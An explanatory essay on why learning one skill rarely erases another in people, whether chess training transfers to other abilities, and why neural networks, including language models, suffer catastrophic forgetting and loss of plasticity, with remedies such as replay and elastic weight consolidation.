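People lose some old knowledge when they learn new things, but rarely all of it. The classic demonstration is by Barnes and Underwood (1959), whose method Delprato describes. People learned eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as *dax* and *regal*, until they could get through the list once without a mistake. They then began a second list with the same syllables but new adjectives, and different groups stopped after 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials. Everyone then had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each syllable.

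People remembered fewer adjectives from the first list the more trials they had spent on the second, and the passage of time could not account for the difference. But the loss was gradual, and McClelland and colleagues note that people could still recall more than half of the first list even when they had learned the second about as well as they were going to. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a neural network on similar lists, and it lost practically all of the first list before it got anything right on the second, an example of catastrophic forgetting.

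Barnes and Underwood let people write the answers from both lists, so that the newer adjective would not stop them from giving the older one. Barnes and Underwood took the remaining loss as a sign that people had unlearned some of the first list. Delprato found that some of this loss was reversible, so at least some of the missing answers must still have been in memory. He asked people who had learned two lists to try repeatedly to recall the first, without telling them whether they were right. They then did better on a final test than people who had not made these attempts. The same attempts did not help people who had learned only one list.

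Holton and colleagues compared people and networks directly. Their online study included 305 adults after exclusions. Each participant learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular planet. They turned a dial to show a plant's position in summer, saw the correct answer, and then did the same for winter. They had to memorise the summer positions one by one, but the winter positions followed a rule. One participant's plants, for example, might all move 120 degrees clockwise from their summer positions.

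After 120 trials, six new plants appeared without any announcement that the task had changed. For a third of the participants (the "Same" group) the rule stayed the same. For another third (the "Near" group) it shifted by 30 degrees, so that 120 might become 150. For the rest (the "Far" group) it shifted by 180 degrees, so that 120 became 300. After another 120 trials the original plants came back. Participants still saw the correct summer positions but no longer saw the winter ones, so their winter answers showed which rule they were now using. For each participant, Holton and colleagues also trained a simple neural network on the same plants in the same order.

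People in the Same and Near groups could use what they had learned to place the new plants, while people in the Far group more or less had to start again. When the old plants came back, many people in the Near group applied the newer rule to them, but few in the Far group did. The estimated probability of using the wrong rule was between 8 and 31 percentage points higher in the Near group. The networks showed a more extreme version of this pattern. They switched completely to the newer rule in the Near condition and went back to the old one without interference in the Far condition.

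Holton and colleagues call people in the Near group "lumpers" if they applied the newer rule to the old plants and "splitters" if they went back to the old rule. Of the 80 people in the group who had learned the second rule, 38 were lumpers and 42 were splitters. The table converts their average scores into degrees of error, where random guessing would give an error of 90 degrees.

| | Lumpers | Splitters |
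|---|---|---|
| Extra winter error when the new plants first appeared | 11° | 38° |
| Winter error for a plant whose winter position they never saw | 34° | 56° |
| Error for the memorised summer positions | 72° | 59° |
| Plants correctly remembered as coming from the first or second half | 76% | 90% |

The lumpers were better at anything that depended on the rule, and the splitters were better at remembering individual plants. So carelessness alone doesn't explain the lumpers' interference, since careless people would have done worse at everything. The lumpers seem to have treated the two halves of the experiment as one task, which helped them at first and hurt them later. But Holton and colleagues caution that a lumper at this task may not be one at others.

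These experiments differ greatly from learning chess and Polish. The one with the plants took about 35 minutes, too short for sleep or for most of the slow consolidation that may protect skills in everyday life. Its participants had also learned the material only weakly, whereas the woman has spoken Spanish since childhood. For both reasons, the damage in these experiments may be greater than the damage one real skill does to another. The experiments also can't detect harm that takes years to appear.

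The experiments by Holton and colleagues are more informative about similarity. They note that Italian is easier to learn for someone who knows French than for someone who knows Korean, but the French speaker may then start using Italian words when speaking French. If their results carry over to real skills, learning Italian would interfere more with the woman's Spanish than learning chess would. This is an extrapolation, because even the Far group was placing plants on a dial, and chess and Spanish differ in many more ways than two rules about plants do. But it fits the results with word lists and the everyday experience of people who mix up two related languages but don't mix up either with chess.

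### Age and lost first languages

The woman may still find Polish hard for reasons unrelated to chess, such as her age. In *A critical period for second language acquisition*, Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018) analysed the results of an online English grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 people. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about age 17 and then declines. Van der Slik and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that a steady decline, without a sharp turning point, fitted many groups of learners better. A forty-year-old is at a disadvantage on either account, though plenty of adults learn to speak a new language well.

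Some of this disadvantage may be forward interference from the languages that adults already know. For example, Japanese does not distinguish the English sounds *r* and *l*, and adult speakers of Japanese often have trouble hearing the difference. But adults may also learn more slowly because their brains have become less plastic with age, or because jobs and children leave them less time to practise. These causes are difficult to separate because people who start later differ from people who start earlier in all these ways at once.

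People can also lose their first language. *Brain imaging of language plasticity in adopted adults* (Pallier et al., 2003) tested eight adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. They must have spoken Korean as children, but they were no better than native French speakers at telling Korean sentences from those in other foreign languages. Brain scans also showed no special response to Korean.

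The children's loss of Korean looks like the closest human equivalent of catastrophic forgetting, but disuse probably caused much of it. The children both stopped hearing Korean and started learning French, and we can't compare them with children who stopped hearing Korean and learned no other language. Children who move abroad with their parents and keep speaking their first language at home commonly retain it while learning another, so learning French is not enough by itself to wipe out Korean.

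The loss may also be less complete than it seems. Pierce and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the unconscious maintenance of a lost first language*, studied girls in Montreal whose French-speaking parents had adopted them from China, at about age one on average. After more than a decade of French, the girls no longer understood any Chinese, but some trace of it had survived. When they heard the tones that distinguish Chinese words, their brains responded like those of girls who had spoken Chinese all their lives, and unlike those of girls who had never learned it.

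### The cost in hours

Even if chess did no harm to her Polish, the woman would still have to find time for both. For *The role of domain-specific practice, handedness, and starting age in chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked 104 Argentine players how much they had practised. Those who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours on average. The figures rely on the players' memories and ranged from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000. Some players had practised for longer than that without becoming masters.

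The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, estimates that English speakers need roughly 600 to 750 hours of classes to reach a professional working level in Spanish, 1,100 in Polish and 2,200 in Mandarin. At an hour a day, the woman would need three years to reach that level in Polish and thirty to master chess.

This comparison is uneven because a chess master is far more exceptional than a diplomat with working Polish. The estimates for languages also leave out homework. It would be fairer to compare working Polish with ordinary club-level chess, which most people can reach in far less time than mastery. People can therefore learn many skills to a useful standard, but very few to the highest one.

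If she has ten hours a week for learning, fifty weeks a year, for thirty years, she has 15,000 hours in total. Becoming a chess master in the average time would leave her about 4,000 hours, enough for three languages as hard as Polish, ignoring homework and the time it takes to keep each skill up. If she instead wanted to master a second skill that takes as long as chess, she would be about 7,000 hours short.

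## Does learning chess make people better at anything else?

The calculation of the woman's hours assumed that time spent on chess improves no other skill. If 11,000 hours of chess also taught her to concentrate, plan and remember, she might master something else much faster than another beginner. Many teachers believe that chess helps children in a similar way.

To show that chess helps people with other things, we need to find a gain. Chess doing no harm to her Polish is not evidence that it helps, because it might make no difference to her Polish.

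### The theory of identical elements

A traditional argument for teaching Latin was that it trained the mind for everything else. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested the underlying idea on much simpler skills. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of various shapes. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses, they estimated the areas of the original shapes again.

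Practice with rectangles helped all but one participant less with other shapes than with similar rectangles. Some people did not improve on the original shapes. Skill at judging one size seemed partly separate even from skill at judging neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single gap like this could be luck, but there were more such gaps than chance would easily explain.

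Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements. For example, someone who has practised estimating the areas of rectangles might judge a triangle by comparing it with a rectangle whose area she remembers. If she has also learned that she usually guesses too low, she might add a little to her estimate for the triangle.

The experiment had only six subjects and no untrained group for comparison. The theory is also vague about what an element is. If a habit of correcting one's guesses counts, a habit of checking one's work presumably does too, and that is useful almost everywhere. The theory therefore doesn't rule out far transfer between tasks as different as chess and Polish, but it suggests looking for something a chess player learns that someone studying Polish could use.

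### What chess players learn

A better memory would help someone learn Polish. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested the memory of a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces. In others, the pieces stood on random squares. The table gives the approximate number of pieces each player placed correctly on the first attempt.

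| | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positions | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Random positions | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master did not remember more of the random positions, as he should have if he simply had a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A master may see a king behind three pawns with a rook beside it as one chunk, while a beginner has to remember five separate pieces. Someone who can hold about five chunks in mind, each of four or five pieces, can remember 20 pieces or more.

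Chunks may also help a master find good moves. Chase and Simon cite the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do but are better at choosing which ones are worth considering.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, and later work has corrected some of the details. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more of the random positions than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's. But players rated 400 points higher, a large difference in strength, remembered only about one more piece from a random position, compared with about five more from a real one. Gobet and Simon think strong players know so many chunks that they sometimes find one by chance in a random position.

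In *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996), Gobet and Simon also found that experts who saw several boards in a row recalled more than the original chunking theory predicted. This required revising the theory, but not the main finding that masters remember chess positions well mostly because they know a lot about chess.

This knowledge would not help the woman remember Polish nouns, and some of it doesn't even help much elsewhere in chess. According to *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), players who specialise in certain openings carry over only part of their skill to positions from other openings.

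### Chess lessons and school results

Chess might still improve something more general, such as concentration. Researchers have tested this by giving chess lessons to some children and not to others. *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies of 2,788 young people who had chess lessons and 2,433 who did not. On average, the chess pupils scored 0.34 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are) higher on school and mental tests. A gain that size would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 37th place. The gain was 0.38 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

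This would be a useful gain, though not an unusual one. ChessBase's *Chess instruction in schools* reports that half of all educational interventions achieve at least 0.40. The larger problem is that in almost all the studies, the children without chess lessons carried on as normal. The chess pupils had a new activity, an enthusiastic instructor and perhaps an expectation of improvement, any of which could have raised their scores. A better study also has an active control group, whose members do something else that is new and interesting.

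*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) shows how much this matters by comparing chess with music lessons and with exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and use information briefly. The gains below are in standard deviations.

| Training | Compared mostly or only with children who carried on as normal | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | 0.10 (one study) |
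| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory exercises | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Compared with active control groups, the gains from music and memory exercises nearly disappear, and the single chess study fits this pattern. But the same memory exercises improved children's performance on *other memory tasks* by 0.44 standard deviations, even compared with an active control group. Studies with active control groups can therefore evidently detect near transfer of this kind.

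Sala and Gobet also ran two experiments in Italian schools. In the first, with 233 children, some classes had 25 hours of chess, some had 25 hours of checkers and some only their normal lessons. All the children then tried to solve six mathematical problems. After Sala and Gobet adjusted for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The second experiment, with Go instead of checkers, also found no clear benefit from chess, but it had only 52 children in three classes. Both experiments would have had trouble detecting a small gain, because the problems were so hard that most children solved very few.

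*Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial, which involved 100 English primary schools and 4,009 pupils aged nine or ten. Some schools, chosen at random, offered 30 hours of chess during the school day. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, experienced players taught the lessons, which were meant to replace subjects such as music or PE. The pupils took national examinations a year after the lessons ended, and Jerrim and colleagues found no evidence that chess had affected their results in mathematics, reading or science.

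In *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017) criticise this trial because any benefit might have faded during the year before the examinations, and because the mathematics examination may have been too easy to reveal improvements, since about half of the pupils scored above 75 percent. Foley worked for the charity that gave the lessons.

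The first criticism is valid if the question is whether chess helps at all, but a gain that disappears within a year would add little to anyone's breadth. The second applies mainly to the best pupils, because the others had plenty of room to improve. The trial also had no active control group, which should have made an apparent benefit easier to find, because if excitement about chess had raised scores for long enough, the rise would have looked like an effect of learning chess.

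A newer trial is slightly more encouraging. *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?* (2026) randomly assigned 42 classrooms in four American schools with many low-income families to either chess lessons or a control group. The 32 weekly lessons explicitly connected chess to patterns, geometry and graphs, and the tests covered the same topics. Overall, the chess pupils did better, but an advantage that large would occur by chance about 6 to 8 percent of the time if the lessons made no difference. Some groups of pupils showed clearer gains, but when researchers examine several groups, some will often do well by chance. If the gains are real, they may have come from the mathematics in the lessons rather than the chess, as the theory of identical elements would predict.

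Sala et al. (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined the evidence on chess with that on music, video games and memory exercises. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* disputes this for music. It reanalyses a later data set of Sala and Gobet's, argues that they left out near transfer for the music groups but not for the active control groups, and finds a gain of 0.23. Music may therefore be an exception, but this does little to support the claims about chess.

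### Why chess players do better on mental tests

Chess players score higher than other people on mental tests, by about half a standard deviation on average. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones. Both patterns could arise even if chess taught people nothing except chess, so they don't show that chess makes people cleverer.

Suppose a school has 50 children with an IQ of 110 and 50 with an IQ of 90. Twenty of the first group join the chess club, but only five of the second. The average IQ is then 106 in the club and 98 outside it, a difference of 8 points, or about half a standard deviation, before anyone has had a lesson. If the children who find chess hard then give up, the gap will grow. This difference is due to selection, meaning who takes up an activity and who persists, rather than to the effect of the activity on them.

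Sala and Gobet favour this explanation because the trials found so little transfer. Selection also explains why the other members of the woman's chess club could reasonably expect a strong newcomer to be good at learning other things. Her skill at chess could be a sign of an ability she already had, rather than the cause of it. One account of such an ability is the g factor, which is meant to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

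### Schooling, reading and learned strategies

Better evidence for wide transfer comes from school itself. Cleverer children tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would again confuse selection with transfer. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that had some way around this problem. Some compared children of almost the same age who were in different school years because their birthdays fell on either side of a cutoff date. Others used changes in the law that kept some children in school longer, or adjusted for intelligence test scores from before the extra schooling. Across 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people, an extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points, depending on the method.

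These gains are large compared with any that chess lessons have reliably produced, but it is unclear how far the transfer goes, because schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, which many IQ tests include. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied about 1,100 Scots who had taken a mental test at age 11 and took others at around 70. Those with more education did better on some tests than their childhood scores predicted. Improvement in several specific skills explained this pattern better than improvement in one general ability.

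The results on schooling also show a limit of the chess trials. A school year has roughly 900 hours of lessons, 30 times as many as the English chess course. If a year of school adds three IQ points, and chess raised IQ as much per hour, the whole course would add a tenth of a point. Even a trial with 4,000 children couldn't detect that. The trials are good evidence against the claim that a short chess course makes children noticeably cleverer, but they provide little evidence about the effects of ten years of serious play, which are unlikely to be tested in a randomised trial.

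Reading is probably the best example of a skill that helps with many others. Someone who can read can learn from a chess book, a Polish grammar or a recipe. This fits the theory of identical elements, since reading is a part of all three activities. There is some evidence that it also improves scores on intelligence tests. Ritchie, Bates and Plomin (2015), in *Does Learning to Read Improve Intelligence?*, followed 1,890 pairs of identical twins in Britain. The twin who read better at an early age tended to do better on later intelligence tests, including tests that involved no words. Identical twins share their genes and usually their home, so neither can easily explain the difference. But something else, such as an illness or a better teacher, could have affected both reading and test scores in one twin.

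A strategy learned for one task can be less useful in others. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. His limit rose from about seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

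People often don't notice that a strategy they know would work on a new problem, even when they can apply it once someone points this out. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, students had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About a tenth of students thought of this unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About three in ten of them then found the solution without a hint, and about three quarters had found it once the experimenters suggested using the story.

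Some strategies may help people learn faster without making them immediately better at anything. For example, while learning Spanish, the woman may have discovered that she remembers words better by testing herself than by rereading a list, which could save her many hours of Polish study. Thorndike and Woodworth recognised that their experiments would miss such an effect, because they measured how well people did on a test and not how quickly they could improve. Most of the chess studies didn't measure speed of improvement either.

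### Reused skills and separate learning

Nobody has measured how much of human breadth comes from reusing skills and how much from learning them separately. The evidence suggests it depends on how closely the skills are related. Once the woman can make one pasta sauce, she can make another with little extra effort, and her Spanish would give her a head start in Italian. But chess helps her very little with cooking or Polish, so she has had to learn most of what she knows about each separately.

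To learn each of them, though, she relied on already being able to understand a teacher, read, count and follow instructions. An identical twin who had never played chess would probably be about as good at Polish, but a twin who had never learned to read would find both Polish and chess openings much harder to study.

Becoming a chess master would probably save the woman little of the time she needs to master an unrelated skill, so the estimate of her hours needs little correction.

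## Why do neural networks lose old skills when they learn new ones?

Learning chess does little to improve the woman's Polish, but it doesn't make her Spanish worse. A neural network that learned Spanish and then chess might lose almost all of its Spanish, because both skills would depend on the same weights.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first demonstrated this in 1989. Besides the word lists mentioned earlier, they taught a small network simple sums. It first learned 17 sums that involve adding 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. It then practised 17 sums that involve adding 2, which a child can learn without forgetting how to add 1. The network's score on the first set fell to 20 percent within five rounds of practice, 1 percent after ten, and zero by the fifteenth.

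The network may have kept more of what it had learned than its score showed. Hetherington and Seidenberg later found that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly. The girls from Montreal similarly kept a trace of their Chinese. However, later work showed that some networks really had lost what they had learned.

### How training on one task changes another

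The *loss* on a task is the measure of error that training reduces. Its *gradient* lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each training step multiplies the gradient by a small number, the *learning rate* η, and subtracts the result from the weights.

We call the old task A and the new task B, with losses L_A and L_B and gradients g_A and g_B. We can work out how a single training step on B affects A as follows.

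1. The step changes the weights by −η g_B.
2. When the weights change slightly, L_A changes by about the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's change times its entry in g_A. A sum of this kind is a dot product.
3. Putting the change from line 1 into line 2 gives: change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B).

If training on tasks A and B would move the weights in mostly the same direction, the dot product of their gradients is positive and practising B lowers the loss on A. If the directions are mostly opposite, the dot product is negative and practising B raises the loss on A. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer as the first case and interference as the second. The dot product is the same in either order, so at any given moment a step on Spanish would harm chess about as much as the reverse.

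Suppose a network has only one weight, w, and its output is w. The correct output is 3 for Spanish and 1 for chess, and the loss is the square of the error. If w is 2, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 for Spanish and 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 for chess. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on chess lowers w to 1.8. The rule predicts that the Spanish loss will rise by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, and it actually rises by 0.44, from 1 to 1.44. If w had started at 0, raising it would have reduced the loss on both tasks, and a step on chess would have lowered the Spanish loss by about 1.2.

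If Spanish and chess instead have separate weights, u and v, both starting at 2, the gradients are (−2, 0) for Spanish and (0, 2) for chess, so their dot product is 0. A step on chess lowers v to 1.8 and leaves the Spanish loss at 1. But separate weights also prevent transfer, so practising chess would not have improved Spanish even if both weights had started at 0.

The rule is accurate only for small steps, and it fails to predict the start of forgetting. In the network with one weight, the Spanish loss is 0 when w is 3. The Spanish gradient is also 0 there, so the rule predicts that training on chess will do no harm. The first step on chess lowers w to 2.6, which raises the Spanish loss to only 0.16. But the Spanish gradient is no longer 0, and every further step raises the loss until it reaches 4, when w is 1. The more sharply the loss curves upwards as the weight leaves its best value,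 the faster the damage grows.

No single value of w suits both tasks. Larger networks usually have some combination of weights that does, but training on one task at a time can miss it. Suppose Spanish requires weight a to equal 1, while chess requires a + b to equal 0. After the network has learned Spanish, a is 1 and b happens to be 1 too. Training on chess alone lowers both weights equally until they reach 0, which ruins the Spanish. Setting a = 1 and b = −1 would have worked for both tasks.

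### Mixing old and new examples

The simplest remedy is joint training, which means training the network on a mix of examples from every task. In the last example, joint training would find a = 1, b = −1, because any harm to Spanish would cause an error on the next Spanish example. However, engineers need all the data at once, and to add a task later they need the old data again. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual way to add a large amount of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on everything. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars each time.

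Joint training can also make a network worse at a task than if it had learned that task alone, which is called negative transfer. If the network with one weight trains on Spanish and chess together, w settles at 2, where the two gradients cancel, and the loss on each task is 1. Training on either task alone would have reduced that task's loss to 0. A second weight would solve the problem here, so negative transfer can be a sign that a network is too small for its tasks.

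Learning many related tasks can make the next one easier to learn. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, taught a network to answer ten yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether they contained a red object. They introduced the questions one at a time, and half of each training set was practice on the old ones. The network took longer to learn the second task than the first, an effect called forward interference. But later tasks became steadily easier, and by the end learning a new task barely hurt its performance on the first. However, the tasks were very similar and the network had practised the first one many times by then, so we can't expect the same result for unrelated skills such as chess and Spanish.

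Replay is a less demanding form of joint training. Engineers store some old examples and mix them with the new ones, much as the hippocampus is thought to replay memories to the neocortex. Riemer and colleagues choose the stored examples so that every example the network has trained on is equally likely to be kept. If the store holds 1,000 examples and the network has trained on 100,000, each has a 1 in 100 chance. As tasks accumulate, either the store has to grow or each task gets a smaller share of it. For this reason, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks.

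Riemer and colleagues also adjust training so that gradients from different examples point in the same direction more often, to make later learning more likely to help old skills than to harm them. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this combination to language models. After every few batches, the procedure moves the weights only part of the way from their old values to their new ones.

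### Separating tasks or protecting weights

Engineers can avoid interference altogether by giving each task its own module and using a router to send each input to the right one. Keeping a copy of the network from before it learned chess is a crude version of this. But the system grows with every task, the router has to identify the task from the input, and a module for Spanish can't help a module for Italian unless they share something. In the 1990s, researchers tried a compromise in which each input activated only a few units of one network, so different inputs shared fewer weights. This reduced forgetting, but the networks handled new examples less well.

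Kirkpatrick and colleagues let tasks share a network but protect the weights that matter most to the old tasks. Experiments on mice partly inspired their method, elastic weight consolidation. When a mouse learns a new skill, some connections between its neurons grow larger and stay larger while it learns other things. If experimenters shrink those connections, the mouse loses the skill. A similar process in people might protect skills that build up slowly and without much help from the hippocampus.

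After a network has learned task A, elastic weight consolidation trains it on task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_A,i)², summed over every weight i.

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value at the end of training on A. F_i measures how important the weight is to A, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The added term pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring with stiffness F_i. Near a good solution to A, F_i measures how sharply the loss on A curves upwards as the weight moves. The method therefore uses information that the gradient does not provide once the network has finished learning A.

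In the example with a and b, Spanish depends on a but not on b, so F is 2 for a and 0 for b, and only changes to a are penalised. Training on chess lowers b to −1 and leaves a at 1, so the network can do both tasks. If both springs were equally stiff, a and b would settle between 1 and 0, and the network would do neither task perfectly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem in a real network. When they protected all its weights equally, it forgot less but couldn't learn the new task properly.

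Researchers tested elastic weight consolidation on images of handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. The network forgot earlier tasks under ordinary training, but with this method it learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

A harder test used sets of ten Atari video games. Each game counted for up to 1 point, awarded for playing at human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With elastic weight consolidation it learned to play several. The system also had a component that recognised which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and a separate store of recent experience for each game. These also helped keep the games apart, but networks trained with and without elastic weight consolidation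 still got clearly different results.

### When earlier training makes later learning harder

Loss of plasticity means that earlier training makes a network worse at learning new things. It is the closest machine counterpart to learning chess and then being unable to learn a language. Dohare and colleagues tested for it with photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They trained a network to tell two kinds apart, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. They tested the network only on the pair it had just been trained on, so forgetting earlier pairs could not directly lower its score.

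On the early pairs, the networks labelled up to 88 percent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, they did little better than a linear network, which has no layers between its input and output, and some did worse. The later pairs were no harder on average, so the networks had become worse at learning.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time and continuing to train it on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same objects, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds, and its accuracy at the end was 5 percent lower. Mixing old examples with new ones therefore does not guarantee that a network will keep its ability to learn.

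A network can lose a skill even when its task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated ant walk on a surface that never changed. It improved for about 3 million time steps and then got much worse, and after 20 million the ant failed every attempt.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in these networks had become inactive or nearly identical to one another. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least-used units to random starting values. In one layer of the network for 100 kinds of object, it reset about one unit every 200 training updates. A reset unit initially has no influence on the units after it, so resetting it does little damage to existing skills. Networks trained this way remained plastic, apparently indefinitely, so neural networks do not inevitably lose plasticity. Dohare and colleagues also note that a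 network that learns only a few tasks may not lose plasticity at all.

The comparison with chess is limited because these networks became poor learners only after a very large amount of training, and other training of the same length might have had the same effect.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The models were trained on eight languages in turn, including English, Chinese and Spanish, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per language in each round. After each round, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and then discarded it.

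In most of the larger models, the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually, further training made it harder. This began after the first round for the two smallest models, but only after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to the point at which the effect appeared:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. A model ten times larger can therefore train for about 6.7 times as long before it starts to lose plasticity. A larger model postpones the problem, but by less than its size would suggest.

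The formula predicts that a model with 7 billion weights would begin to lose plasticity after about 9 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama-3-8B, which is slightly larger, on 15 trillion. But the prediction extrapolates far beyond the sizes that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested, and the effect they measured was small. Differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often hid it. Their results are evidence that language models can lose some plasticity, but they don't show that large models become unable to learn.

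### How much do language models forget?

Early language models could lose much of their language ability when they learned arithmetic. Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, gave BERT, a language model from 2018, further training on sums. Its scores fell on eight of nine kinds of language task. Its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.59 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, its accuracy fell from 84 percent to 33 percent, which is what guessing would give. The exception was a pronoun task on which BERT had scored only 56 percent to begin with, so its score had little room to fall.

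Sharma and colleagues then added elastic weight consolidation and changed how the model learned numbers. The new model scored 0.58 on the grammar test and 98 percent on sums like those it had practised. Another team had kept BERT's language skills mostly intact by mixing a million examples of text into the arithmetic training, whereas Sharma and colleagues needed no extra text.

Developers now fine-tune language models in several stages, and each stage could damage the model's existing knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) used 12 sets of multiple-choice questions to compare models before and after such training, across nearly 30 combinations of model and training.

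Harmon and colleagues checked each question separately, because an average can hide forgetting. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, it may have forgotten ten answers and learned ten others. They also corrected for guessing. If each question has four possible answers, a model that gets 20 questions wrong has probably guessed about seven others correctly, and some of those guesses will be wrong next time even if the model has forgotten nothing.

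Researchers found low to moderate forgetting overall. When models first learned to follow instructions or reason, they often improved at mathematics and logic. The largest losses tended to be in cultural and other factual knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less. One model specialised in mathematics lost much more than the others, so developers can't assume the damage will be small.

In some of these cases, a model may retain the knowledge but become worse at giving it when asked. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised in programming might answer a question about an American president and then carry on writing code, with the answer buried in it. It did better after seeing a few examples of the expected format, so it had probably retained the knowledge.

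### Learning by imitation and by reward

How much a language model forgets also depends on how it learns the new skill. Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to produce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation on Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights. They taught it mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated skills such as common-sense reasoning and programming. They also taught a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Because some training settings cause more forgetting than others, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared each method's best results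 at the same level of new skill. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while imitation damaged them, especially when the new skill was mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how much training had changed the model's answers *on the new task*. They measured the change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to the same answers. It accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71 percent in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to change the answers less because it builds on ones the model was already fairly likely to give. Imitation can push a model towards someone else's answers even when its own would have been just as good.

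If this explanation is right, imitation should cause little forgetting when the examples are close to what the model would have produced anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the small network, which had to label pictures of digits as odd or even. Any odd digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an odd digit, and likewise for even digits, so there were many correct ways to label the pictures. They worked out which correct labels would change the network's behaviour least and trained it to imitate those. It then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

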